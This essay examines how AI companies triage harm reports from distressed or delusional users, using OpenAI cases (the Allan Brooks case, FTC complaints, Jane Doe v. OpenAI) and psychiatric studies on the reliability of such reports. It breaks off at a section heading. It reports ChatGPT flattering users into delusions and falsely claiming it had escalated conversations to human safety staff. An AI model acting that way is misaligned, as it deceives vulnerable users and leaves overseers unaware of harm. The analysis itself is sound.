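# How AI companies should triage harm reports from people whose reliability is in doubt

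## What must a company decide when someone reports that its model harmed them?

A harm report is any message, from anyone and by any route, telling a company that its model's behaviour hurt or endangered someone. AI chatbot companies get these reports from users, users' families, people who never used the chatbot, and lawyers. Some senders can't explain themselves clearly, some believe things that are untrue, and some are preparing to sue. The harm may itself have made the sender hard to believe, because a person who came to a false belief through a chatbot will describe the experience in terms of that belief. The company must still do triage, which means deciding which reports get attention first, how much, and from whom.

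*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that in March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other company leaders began getting puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman forwarded the emails to a few deputies and asked them to investigate. Although one such email looks like fan mail, an influx of them is a signal, meaning information from one or more reports that suggests a harm worth investigating but does not yet prove it.

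Updates in early 2025 had made ChatGPT more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with and flatter users at the expense of truth. Many users found this annoying, but it is more dangerous for someone who is forming a delusion (a false belief kept despite clear evidence against it), because the chatbot agrees where a friend might object. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose a mechanism of this kind, in which a user's existing vulnerabilities and habits of use combine with the chatbot's sycophancy and confident falsehoods. Newspapers call the result "AI psychosis" (psychosis is a loss of touch with reality). The phrase is not an established diagnosis, and the literature review *The Parallel Consultation* argues that the case reports behind it cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

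### Who reports, and by which route

The most immediate way for a user to report harm is the feedback button beside a reply. It records whether the user liked the reply, and a person with a flattering delusion may like a reply that reinforces it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update within days because users found its flattery absurd. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams then found they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked.

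People with more to say write to an executive or to the support address, as Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Toronto, did. Others go to a regulator. The magazine Gizmodo used a freedom of information request to get a year of complaints about ChatGPT from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. There were 93, many about matters such as cancelling a subscription. Gizmodo's *This Was Trauma by Simulation* prints several about mental health. In one, a mother in Utah reports that her son is having a delusional breakdown and that ChatGPT is advising him not to take his medication. She had not approached OpenAI because she could not find a contact number. In another, a user in Pennsylvania says ChatGPT repeatedly assured them that it had already passed a problem to human support and was contacting the staff every hour. No human had heard anything, so a user in that position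 wrongly believes that a harm report is on its way.

Some people report harm from conversations they took no part in. A California woman alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT fed her former partner's delusions and helped him persecute her, and that OpenAI ignored three warnings, according to The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner's delusions*. Lawyers bring a growing share of the allegations. A court has coordinated a number of mental health cases into one California proceeding, and OpenAI said in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that it expected plaintiffs' attorneys to file more. In June 2026, several states subpoenaed the company over user safety, according to Condon's Associated Press report *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026).

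People who report harm have seen different parts of what happened. The user has read the model's replies, while a mother may have watched her son stop sleeping without ever reading his conversation with the model. A stalking victim knows only the consequences of the conversation. The company has the chat log, its stored record of what the user and the model wrote, but usually can't see anything of the user's life.

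### Distressed, deluded, litigious

The word "unreliable" can refer to three largely unrelated doubts about a person who reports harm. When a reporter is distressed, the company may doubt how clearly they are reporting, because they may scramble the order of events and mention the important fact last or not at all. When a reporter is delusional, the company may doubt what they believe. When a reporter is suing, the company may doubt their motive and therefore suspect that they have chosen to leave something out. Yet a terrified reporter can be right in every detail, a deluded one can be calm and orderly, and a plaintiff who wants a settlement can attach an accurate transcript.

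Each reason for doubting a reporter also calls for a different response. If the person is distressed, the company can follow up with simpler questions. If the person is deluded, it can separate their claims about the world from their claims about what appeared on the screen. If it doubts the person's motive, it can look for parts of the conversation missing from the report.

One of the FTC complaints that Gizmodo obtained raises all three doubts. A user in North Carolina demands injunctions and "financial clawbacks", accuses the company of stealing the user's "soulprint", and ends by pleading for help and admitting to feeling very alone. A reader who stopped at "soulprint" would miss the plea. Another complaint, from Washington State, is full of phrases like "post-recursion trauma symptoms", but it also gives a date (11 April 2025), a duration (57 minutes) and a count (71 exchanges). It alleges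 that ChatGPT assured the user for most of an hour that they were not hallucinating, then took the assurances back. One sentence describes the complaint as testimony "from within the system itself", which suggests that ChatGPT drafted some of it. If so, the strange style is poor evidence about the user, and ChatGPT may have invented the exact figures. OpenAI could check them against the log, but Gizmodo could not because the FTC had redacted the complaints.

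### The four questions

Every harm report raises four questions, and a company needs to answer each on its own evidence:

1. Is anyone in danger now?
2. Did the model do what the report alleges?
3. Did that contribute to the harm?
4. Could it happen to others?

In an invented example, a man writes to a company's support address: "Your chatbot has chosen me to save the world. On 3 May it told me my pills were blocking the message, so I stopped them. I haven't slept since Sunday. My lawyer will be in touch."

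The man who made the report may well be in danger. He has stopped taking his medication and is not sleeping, and both are reasons for a person at the company to reply quickly, even if the chatbot wrote none of what he alleges.

A man who believes a chatbot has appointed him to save the world may be entirely right about what it wrote to him on 3 May, even though the mission is imaginary. The company can check his report against the log, which will usually show what the model wrote, though not always whether it was acceptable. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians judging model responses in such conversations agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time. The company may also need more than one day's log, because some warning signs look harmless until someone reads them beside an earlier conversation, according to OpenAI's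 *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026).

Contribution is much harder to establish. Perhaps the man stopped his pills in April, and the sleeplessness and sense of mission followed from that. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to hospital after a week of insomnia and bizarre behaviour. She had delusions of grandeur and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. When her parents confiscated her phone, they found thousands of messages over three months, including chatbot replies suggesting that she had supernatural powers. The alleged conduct was therefore documented, but she also had a family history of mood disorder, trouble at school, romantic rejections and probably a virus, and she regularly drank highly caffeinated energy drinks. She was eventually diagnosed with bipolar disorder.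 Aquilina counts the chatbot as a risk in combination with the other factors, which seems to be the most that one case can support.

In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched psychiatric notes at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee from December 2022 to April 2026 and found 28 patients whose chatbot use had worsened their psychosis. They judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of them and had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use. The review *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* notes that people with psychosis have built the technology of the day into their delusions for over a century. A report that blames a chatbot may therefore come from someone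 whose illness had little to do with one. It may also come from someone who was already ill and whom the chatbot made worse, so a prior illness does not rule out harm from the model.

Whether the same thing could happen to others depends far more on the model than on the man. If the reply of 3 May reflects how the company trained the model, other people are getting similar replies. After OpenAI withdrew its flattering April 2025 update, it restored the late March version as the default for hundreds of millions of people. Altman also counted that version among the "too sycophant-y" ones. A complaint about one conversation in those weeks was therefore also evidence about how the model was replying to other users.

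A company must decide separately whether the allegation is true, whether the person is in danger now, and whether other users are at risk, because one answer doesn't settle the others. Suppose a man says a chatbot told him to stop taking his pills, but the log shows that it urged him to keep taking them and see a doctor. His allegation is false, but he is still in danger. If he instead writes a year later, well and rested, with the transcript attached, he doesn't need urgent help, but the risk to other users may be as high as ever.

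Under OpenAI's published procedure for dangerous chats, reviewers judge the user, whereas most harm reports require a judgment about the model. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that flag a conversation and trained reviewers who then decide whether the user has broken the rules or may commit violence, and whether to escalate or dismiss the case. A reviewer could correctly clear the man of any violation without ever considering whether the reply about his pills was safe.

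### The two errors

A company can dismiss a true report or chase a false one, and it cannot drive both errors to zero. OpenAI describes the same bind in its automated detection. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that really are unsafe, recall is the share of unsafe conversations that the system catches, and useful recall comes at the price of some false alarms. (How far a reporter's state of mind should shift the odds is partly a matter of arithmetic.)

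When a company dismisses a true report, the harm falls mainly on people outside the company. The reporter may go on talking to the same model. People around the reporter may be at risk, and so may users who have not yet reported anything. The company faces lawsuits or damage to its reputation only later, and sometimes not at all.

Investigating a false report takes up staff time straight away, and that time is scarce. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it already has, so time spent on a baseless report delays work on others. Acting on a false report can also harm people outside the company. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that a judge in the stalking case ordered OpenAI to keep the former partner's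 account suspended until a further hearing. The suspension protects the woman if her account is right, but if a reporter in her position were wrong, a man would lose his account, and reviewers might read his private conversations, on the word of someone he had fallen out with. When OpenAI made its default model less validating in August 2025, some users complained that it had turned cold and that they had lost a friend. A company that retrained its model because of a false report would impose that loss on users without any benefit.

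Following up a report uses a company's resources immediately, while the harm from dismissing one falls mostly on other people, so a company left to itself will probably dismiss too many. The balance between these risks also differs across the four questions. A prompt, kind reply with a crisis number does little damage if the sleepless man turns out to be fine, so weak evidence should be enough to send it. Sending the police to his home requires stronger evidence. Paying him compensation requires establishing the model's contribution to the harm, which may take years. If the company judged the whole message either "credible" or "not credible", it would need as much proof to send the crisis number as to pay compensation.

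### How many people this could concern

OpenAI published the best-known figures in October 2025. It estimated that in a given week, 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users fall into more than one group. With 800 million weekly users at the time, 0.07% comes to 560,000 people and 0.15% to 1.2 million. By mid-2026 ChatGPT had close to a billion weekly users, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). The same rates would then give about 700,000 and 1.5 million people, but OpenAI's updates of February and May 2026 contain no new rates, so it is unknown whether the old ones still hold.

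These are counts of people who show signs, whatever the cause. Many of them would be ill or suicidal even if ChatGPT did not exist, so 560,000 is not the number of people it harmed. Such conversations are also so rare that, as OpenAI admits, small differences in measurement can change the count a good deal. The count covers the period after GPT-5, which flatters users less, replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so it does not include that spring. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk, since studies suggest that 5 to 15% of the population could be prone to delusional thinking. In *About Chatbot Psychosis*, Raicu quotes a more general caution from Steven Adler, who led safety projects at OpenAI until late 2024, that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them.

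The newer hospital figure is lower, at 0.013%, or 28 Vanderbilt patients among the 215,712 whose records Bergson and colleagues searched. It seems to agree with OpenAI's figure less closely than they suggest, because OpenAI counted users who showed signs for any reason in a single week, while the hospital study counted patients over more than three years whose clinicians had mentioned a chatbot in their records. The study would miss cases where clinicians never asked about chatbots, so 0.013% is probably too low even for Vanderbilt.

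Very few reports reach anyone compared with these numbers. The FTC's 93 complaints in a year covered every kind of grievance about ChatGPT. The New York Times (Hill and Valentino-DeVries) had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Seventeen of the 28 Vanderbilt patients were in their first psychotic episode, and people in that state may not recognise what is happening to them. Others have a reason to stay silent. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed James, who had come to believe that ChatGPT was alive and spent $900 on a computer setup to free it from OpenAI. He tried to keep the plan secret from the company because he thought its staff would shut the chatbot down if they found out. While a user holds a belief like that, a relative is more likely than the user to report the harm first.

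## What happened to the reports that AI companies received?

How a company handled a particular harm report usually becomes public only when somebody sues, requests government records or persuades employees to talk. Four episodes are public in enough detail to trace from the first message to the company's response, and all four concern OpenAI. This doesn't show that its competitors do better, because ChatGPT is the most popular chatbot and the one that lawyers and journalists have examined most closely. Google faces a comparable lawsuit over its chatbot Gemini. Edelson PC's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page summarising the law firm's cases, alleges that Gemini drew a man into a delusion and sent him, armed with knives, to a place near Miami International Airport, but it does not allege that Google received and mishandled a warning.

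### The emails of March 2025

The people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had wrote directly to Altman and other OpenAI leaders. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the messages "got it on our radar" as a behaviour the company had not seen before. Altman asked his deputies to look into it, but the journalists do not report what the deputies concluded or whether anybody wrote back.

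The deputies could not easily have found out how many users the emails represented. OpenAI had an investigations team, but it was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and, because the law requires it, material that exploits children. Nobody was yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so the company had no figures to tell whether the emails came from a few unusual people or from a small part of a very large group. The emails also read like fan mail, so a support team that sorts messages by how angry or injured the writer sounds would have put them near the bottom.

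Some of OpenAI's staff had worried about something similar five years earlier. In 2020 the company was selling outside developers access to its language model, and its customers included the makers of Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on social media that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, an OpenAI policy researcher, tested how the model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Kwon may be right that the behaviour in the emails was new, but the company already had reason to think that vulnerable people would depend on a chatbot.

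A month after the emails, OpenAI was choosing its next update to GPT-4o, the default model at the time. Engineers made many candidate versions, kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety tests, and tried those on samples of users. Users preferred the replies of a version known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back the next day after using it. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH by hand and objected that it was too eager to prolong conversations and flattered people extravagantly. But OpenAI had no finished test for sycophancy that could back up the team's impression, and it chose HH based on the usage figures.

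OpenAI released HH on Friday 25 April 2025. Its most vocal users complained immediately. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and HH replied that it had potential. By Sunday the company had decided to go back to the late March version, known as GG. On Monday its teams met in an improvised war room to find out what had gone wrong.

The people who complained in April described much the same tendency as the people who wrote in March, but OpenAI responded to the April complaints much faster. It withdrew HH in two days, whereas the nearest thing to a product change in response to the March emails was the less flattering GPT-5, in August. One reason is that the people who complained in April recognised the flattery and mocked it in public, while the people who wrote in March had believed it. The April complaints were also easier to act on, whoever made them,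 because they all concerned one new version with a known release date, and an older version was ready to replace it. The March emails didn't mention a version or a date, so an engineer who took every one of them seriously would still have had to work out what to change.

GG was also sycophantic, so OpenAI had fixed the behaviour that ordinary users found embarrassing but left a milder form in place for the users most likely to be deceived by it.

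Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe OpenAI gradually combining the March emails with the April episode, users' accounts online, and its research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. That research included a survey of more than 4,000 users and a month-long study of 981 people, and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Altman then acknowledged publicly that ChatGPT could cause serious problems for a very small share of mentally fragile users. The emails were therefore useful as a signal, although OpenAI took much longer to act on them than on a public joke about cereal.

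### Allan Brooks and the reports that ChatGPT never sent

In May 2025, shortly after OpenAI went back to GG, the Toronto recruiter Allan Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint*, his lawyers allege that over the next three weeks the chatbot persuaded him that he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics, that it could break the encryption protecting global payments, and that he had to warn people. He spent more than 300 hours on these conversations and asked for a reality check over 50 times. With ChatGPT's help, he wrote to the US National Security Agency, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and several other bodies. When nobody replied, ChatGPT told him it was because the discovery was so serious, and that at least one security agency was probably watching him.

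Those agencies presumably thought that leaving a strange message unanswered was harmless, but Brooks took their silence as further evidence. AI companies receive messages from people in the same condition, and they can't assume the sender will take silence as a polite no.

Brooks stopped believing his theory after he described it to Gemini, which put the chance that it was true at close to zero. He then confronted ChatGPT and asked it to tell OpenAI what had happened. It replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". When he asked for proof, it wrote that it had sent several critical flags to the company's Trust and Safety and policy teams, and that staff would review the conversation by hand as a "high-severity incident".

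None of this was true. ChatGPT produces text, and it can say that it has sent a report even if OpenAI hasn't connected it to a function that sends one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later studied the whole conversation of more than a million words. In Nolan (2025), *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, he explained that he had worked at the company for four years and knew that its chatbot lacked this ability, but ChatGPT's claims were so convincing that he asked OpenAI whether it had been added. The company confirmed that it had not. An exhausted man who had just discovered that he could not trust his own judgment had little chance of working this out if Adler needed to ask.

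Brooks also emailed OpenAI's support address to "formally report a deeply troubling experience". He offered full transcripts, described the psychological effect on him, and said he feared for others who might not manage to step away. By then he no longer believed in the mathematics. A company could hardly ask for a better report, since it came from a lucid user who had the evidence and explained why others might be in danger.

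The two surviving accounts of OpenAI's reply to Brooks appear to conflict. Adler found that the company's responses were largely generic or misdirected, including advice about personalisation settings, and that nobody in support passed the case to Trust and Safety. Tech Justice Law Project quotes a support agent who wrote that the company understood the gravity of the situation and that Brooks's experience revealed "a critical failure in the safeguards". The most likely explanation is that both accounts are right but describe different emails, because the Project also says that Brooks had to write several times before a person answered. The agent's quoted lines agree with Brooks's description of events, but they don't show that the agent had opened a transcript or that anyone who could change the model ever heard about the case.

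OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress by directing them to professional help, strengthening safeguards and encouraging breaks. This response concerns the model and does not address why Brooks's emails received the replies they did.

His lawyers also make a weak argument that OpenAI was aware of his condition. They cite a list ChatGPT wrote, after Brooks confronted it, of what the episode had done to him, including skipped meals and calls to security agencies. But the list could not have made OpenAI's staff aware of anything if none of them read it. Adler later showed that OpenAI's own detection tools could have picked out much of ChatGPT's behaviour in the conversation, but he found no connection between those tools and anyone who would act.

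### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

Brooks at least reached OpenAI, unlike the mother in Utah who complained to the FTC. Others wrote to the FTC apparently hoping that OpenAI would read their complaints. In one complaint that Gizmodo obtained, a person in Virginia in their early sixties describes weeks of conversation in which ChatGPT narrated murder investigations, surveillance and assassination threats as if they were real. The writer had been awake for more than 24 hours, afraid of being killed. They ask for the complaint to be treated "not as feedback-but as a formal harm report" and escalated to OpenAI's Trust and Safety leadership. They also ask for an investigation of their conversation logs, immediate contact from a human representative of the company, a written acknowledgement and compensation.

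Almost everything in that request is something only OpenAI could do. The FTC cannot look up a conversation log on its own or call a frightened user that night on the company's behalf. Gizmodo does not report whether the agency forwarded any of the complaints, and OpenAI did not reply when Gizmodo asked for comment.

The dates in the complaints all precede the release of HH on 25 April, though nobody outside the agency can verify them. The Utah mother complained in March 2025. The Pennsylvania user whom ChatGPT had told to rest because human help was coming described conversations from 3 to 5 April, and the Washington user who asked whether they were hallucinating described events on 11 April. Three redacted complaints prove very little about a product with hundreds of millions of users, but someone at OpenAI who had read them that weekend would have had a reason to doubt that going back to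 the March version would solve the problem.

Brooks's case also makes the Pennsylvania complaint more credible. The complaint alleged that ChatGPT claimed to be in touch with human staff, and seven weeks later ChatGPT wrote something very similar to Brooks. The transcript records that claim, and Adler confirmed with OpenAI that it was false. Without this evidence, the allegation sounds like a misunderstanding by somebody who was ill and upset. The two reporters had no apparent connection. One went to the FTC and the other to a support inbox, so probably nobody was in a position to notice that they had described the same fault.

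These complaints also cite confessions by ChatGPT, which deserve less weight. The Pennsylvania user writes that ChatGPT later confessed to misleading them because it was "programmed to put the brand before customer well-being". A February 2025 complaint from a self-described independent researcher relies largely on the chatbot's admission that it was dangerous and designed to deceive. ChatGPT had no better access to OpenAI's motives than to its staff, and in both cases it was agreeing with an accuser, so its confessions are about as unreliable as its promises to escalate. Someone reading such a complaint has to disregard the confession but still consider the conversation that led to it.

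### Jane Doe v. OpenAI

The stalking case is the best documented of the four, because Doe (2026) attached emails, including several from OpenAI, to her sworn *Declaration of Jane Doe*. Most of the account of what happened inside the company is allegation. When Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026) opened the case on 9 April 2026, neither Doe nor her lawyers had seen her former partner's chat logs. They inferred what the logs contained from documents he sent her, emails he copied her on and changes in his behaviour.

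The man, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, believed he had invented a cure for sleep apnoea and that it threatened powerful interests. When Doe urged him in July 2025 to get an outside opinion, he answered that ChatGPT scored him "a level 10 in sanity". He was also using ChatGPT to write pseudo-clinical reports about her, full of invented scores, and sending them to her friends and colleagues.

On 28 August 2025, OpenAI deactivated a man's account for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed, and that afternoon the company told him it had carefully reviewed the account, was upholding its decision and would consider no further appeals. He appealed again, and less than 23 hours after the refusal OpenAI wrote that it had deactivated the account by mistake and apologised for the inconvenience. He later complained that the first review had taken 33 minutes.

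Edelson PC alleges that a human member of the safety team restored the account even though it contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion". The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI did not say in its email who made the decision or why. The title comes from a screenshot that the man sent Doe. Elsewhere in the same document, her lawyers date it to about 25 September, four weeks after the restoration, so the conversation may not have existed when the reviewer looked.

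A second title in the screenshot, "Fetal suffocation calculation", sounds worse than it probably was. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, suggests that the title refers to the man's theory that sleep apnoea in pregnant women suffocates their babies. Its author calls this guesswork, but the file names that the man sent OpenAI are evidence for it. The man suspected that the word "aerosolized", in work about breathing, had set off the weapons flag. If he was right, the flag was a false alarm and the reviewer was correct to remove it. A bomb threat in January is not evidence that he was discussing weapons of mass killing with ChatGPT in August, so his later arrest does not settle the matter, although his victim's lawyers say it does.

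The reviewer may have missed a different reason for concern. A reviewer who checks an account only for weapons material can correctly find none and still restore chatbot access, with an apology, to a man who is losing touch with reality. If anyone had been asked to look for signs of that, they would have found plenty in his long conversations.

His paid subscription had not come back with the account, so he sent several complaints to OpenAI's Trust and Safety address, one with a link to a report on Doe that gave her full name. On 31 August a member of the support staff replied from that address, advising him to check that he was logged into the correct account and asking for a screen recording. He answered in capitals that he needed help very fast, begged for a telephone call, and called it a matter of life or death. He said he was writing about 215 scientific papers and appended a long list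 of documents, which he was producing so quickly that he had no time to read them. The support reply was a sensible answer to a customer who can't log in, but his messages were also, in effect, a harm report about himself.

Doe wrote to OpenAI on 13 November, within hours of the man sending the company another email, titled "CRIMINAL_DISCOVERY", and secretly copying her in. She sent her notice to three OpenAI addresses and copied in an FBI agent and a San Francisco police officer. She gave the man's name and email address and identified him as her former boyfriend and stalker. She described a ChatGPT report that scored her 31.2 out of 120, which he had sent to her family and managers, and explained that the official-looking documents were reinforcing his delusions and making him less predictable. She asked the company to ban him permanently and keep his data, and offered further documents.

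An agent from the support team, not Trust and Safety, answered the next day. The agent called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and said that the company was carefully reviewing it but could not discuss action against a particular user for privacy reasons. She says she heard nothing more. The company might not have told her even if it had banned him. But her lawyers, Edelson PC, claim in *Plaintiff Jane Doe’s Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) that the account remained active and unrestricted until they contacted OpenAI in April.

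Meanwhile, the man became more menacing. In voicemails at the end of December, he said he was checking whether she was alive and that she had little time to get out with her "legs intact". On 6 January he texted, "Who is going to kill you?" Police arrested him later that month, and prosecutors charged him with four felonies involving bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility. The state took too long to transfer him from jail, and on 8 April a judge ordered his release.

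Her lawyers contacted OpenAI that day and sued the next day. According to Bloomberg Government, OpenAI said it had suspended the account on 8 April, when it was first informed of the situation. That is hard to reconcile with the email of 14 November, unless "the situation" means only his release. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) quotes a public statement in which the company said it was reviewing the filing, had suspended the relevant accounts and had continued to improve how ChatGPT responds to distress. The statement does not mention what staff did with Doe's notice.

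On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended until a hearing on 6 May and to give the man's chat logs to Doe's lawyers by 17 April. OpenAI had objected that a total ban from ChatGPT could violate the man's right to free speech. The Volokh Conspiracy takes that concern seriously, partly because the man had no chance to speak at the hearing, but notes that it would not arise if OpenAI chose to close the account itself. The order was temporary and did not decide whether the company had been negligent. Robert Tauler, an outside lawyer quoted in Daily Journal's *Lawsuit claims OpenAI model fueled man's violent breakdown*, said that Doe may have difficulty proving the alleged harms.

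A ban in November might not have stopped the threats. He made most of them by telephone, and he could have moved to another chatbot. Doe's lawyers allege that he used ChatGPT to encode one threatening message to her family, but in her sworn statement she says only that he told the family to decode it with any AI. A ban would more plausibly have stopped him from using ChatGPT to produce new reports about her, and such reports were the subject of her complaint.

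AI companies will probably receive more notices like Doe's. Dupré writes in *Woman Sues OpenAI, Saying ChatGPT Unleashed a Vicious Stalker Against Her* that the news site Futurism has identified at least ten cases in which a chatbot fed a user's fixation on another person. The targets of these fixations have no account to complain from and no transcript to attach.

### Where the reports were lost

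The surviving correspondence offers little evidence that these reports failed because OpenAI doubted the people who made them. One agent agreed with Brooks that the safeguards had failed, and another called Doe's account extremely serious. There is no sign that the complaint from the mother in Utah ever reached the company, so nobody there is known to have disbelieved her. Staff may have been more sceptical than their polite replies suggest, and what they said to one another about these cases is not public. But a better method of judging credibility would not have helped a report that had no route to the company, and it would have done little for one that stayed with staff whose job was to restore subscriptions and explain settings.

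The March emails, by contrast, went to people with all the authority they needed, but no team below them was responsible for investigating psychological harm. Altman's deputies could take an interest in the messages but had no established way to use them to count affected users or to design a test that the next update had to pass.

Doe's report failed at a later stage. Someone read it and promised a review, but there is no evidence that anyone was responsible for the case afterwards. Her report also included the man's email address, which OpenAI could have used to connect it with the earlier warnings. The August deactivation, the appeals and his frantic emails all concerned the same user, and OpenAI's appeal correspondence carried a case number that he kept in the subject line of his replies. A search for his address should have found all of these records within minutes. Each could be explained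 innocently on its own, as a false weapons alarm, a customer angry about his subscription, or a bitter dispute between former partners, but together they showed a man in a delusional state who was using the product against a named woman.

Searching by account, however, would not have connected Brooks with the stranger in Pennsylvania. They had different troubles, but ChatGPT kept writing both of them the same sentence about help being on the way. To find that pattern, someone has to file reports by what the model did as well as by who was involved, and include those that people sent to a regulator because they could not find the company's number.

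## How much does a reporter's state of mind say about whether the report is true?

When a harm report reaches someone with the authority to act on it, that person still has to decide how much of it to believe, and the most obvious thing about the message may be that the sender is ill. The closest research comes from psychiatry. Childhood abuse appears to raise the risk of psychosis, but most of the evidence comes from patients' own accounts of their childhood, so researchers have had to study how accurately people with psychosis report their past.

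### What psychosis does to an account of the past

Fisher, Craig and colleagues (2009) questioned people with a first episode of psychosis about abuse before the age of 16 (*Reliability and comparability of psychosis patients' retrospective reports of childhood abuse*). They compared the answers with clinical case notes and asked some of the patients again seven years later. Kappa, their measure of agreement, is 0 when two sources agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. For sexual abuse, kappa was 0.53 against the case notes and 0.59 over the seven years. For physical abuse, it was 0.39 and 0.63. Agreement was middling, so the answers carried real information, but many didn't match the case notes or the later answers.

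The answers also showed no connection with how severe a patient's psychotic symptoms were at the time. If delusions were producing these reports, the sickest patients should have reported abuse more often. But the evidence is limited, because only 30 of 84 patients took part in the follow-up, according to *Stability of childhood maltreatment self-reports* (Coleman, Al-Jaber and colleagues, 2026). Case notes may also contain little more than what the patient once told a clinician, so a match may show only that the patient gave the same answer twice.

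Reports of violence in adulthood are closer to those an AI company receives, because the events are more recent. Goodman, Thompson and colleagues (1999), in *Reliability of reports of violent victimization and posttraumatic stress disorder*, asked 50 people with serious mental illnesses, such as schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, about sexual and physical abuse in adulthood and sexual abuse in childhood. Their answers were mostly consistent from one occasion to the next.

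Coleman and colleagues pooled 49 studies in which researchers had questioned the same people about childhood maltreatment twice, on average 2.4 years apart. The correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.79, where 1 would be perfect. It was 0.83 among clinical patients and only 0.62 in samples representing the general population. The clinical samples covered many conditions besides psychosis, but they don't support the idea that psychiatric patients keep changing their story. Healthy people change their answers quite often. The review *Why do prospective and retrospective measures of maltreatment differ?* cites a study of 7,466 adults, 39% of whom gave inconsistent answers 12 years apart. A company that rejected every report that changed between tellings would reject reports from many healthy people.

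If a person's account stays consistent over time, it probably isn't a product of one bad night, but consistency is much weaker evidence that the account is true. Delusions last, so a man who thinks a chatbot has appointed him to save the world will probably say the same thing in May and in August. Coleman and colleagues suggest that psychiatric patients may give stable answers partly because they ruminate, search for causes and go over the past in therapy, and all of these could preserve a mistaken account as well as a correct one.

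Outside evidence often doesn't settle whether a report is true. *Measuring childhood maltreatment to predict early-adult psychopathology* compares what 18-year-olds said about their childhoods with what informants had reported at the time. Agreement between the two, measured by kappa, was never above 0.31. Most of the young adults who reported maltreatment had no matching report from childhood, and many others had such a report but reported no maltreatment at 18. Informants miss much of what happens inside a family, so the mismatch doesn't show that the young adults were wrong.

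Unlike these studies, *A comparison between self-report and interviewer-rated retrospective reports of childhood abuse* (Gayer-Anderson, Reininghaus and colleagues, 2020) directly compares people with psychosis to healthy people. The study included 234 patients in a first episode of psychosis and 293 people from the same part of London. Everyone filled in a questionnaire and gave a long interview, which trained researchers rated. The team found no strong evidence that the patients' questionnaire answers were less valid than the other group's.

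The detailed results are a little less reassuring. Among people whose interviews the researchers rated as showing no serious sexual abuse, 16% of patients had reported it on the questionnaire, compared with 7% of the healthy group. The figures were 23% and 7% for emotional abuse, and 15% and 2% for physical abuse.

The paper does not give likelihood ratios, but they can be calculated from its published counts. A likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. If the interview is treated as correct, a patient's report of abuse had a likelihood ratio of about 5 for sexual abuse, 4 for emotional abuse and 3.5 for physical abuse. The healthy group's ratios were about 11, 12 and 26, although the last depends on just four people. Patients' reports were therefore good evidence, and healthy people's reports were at least twice as strong.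 However, the interview could miss real abuse. Someone who could tick a box but could not bear to describe the abuse to a stranger would be counted as making a false report.

*A comprehensive review of auditory verbal hallucinations* notes research indicating that psychiatric patients have a strong tendency to under-report abuse. *Childhood maltreatment trauma* cites a similar conclusion about the general population, that people fail to report real abuse more often than they report abuse that did not happen.

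These findings don't apply directly to chatbots. The abuse studies may overstate how reliable chatbot reports are, because a patient's delusion usually has little to do with a childhood memory but may be the main subject of a report about a chatbot. They may also understate it, because the patients were recalling events from years or decades earlier, while a chatbot user may be copying words from a screen. Still, the studies make it hard to defend a rule of disregarding any report from a psychotic person.

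### What a diagnosis does to the listener

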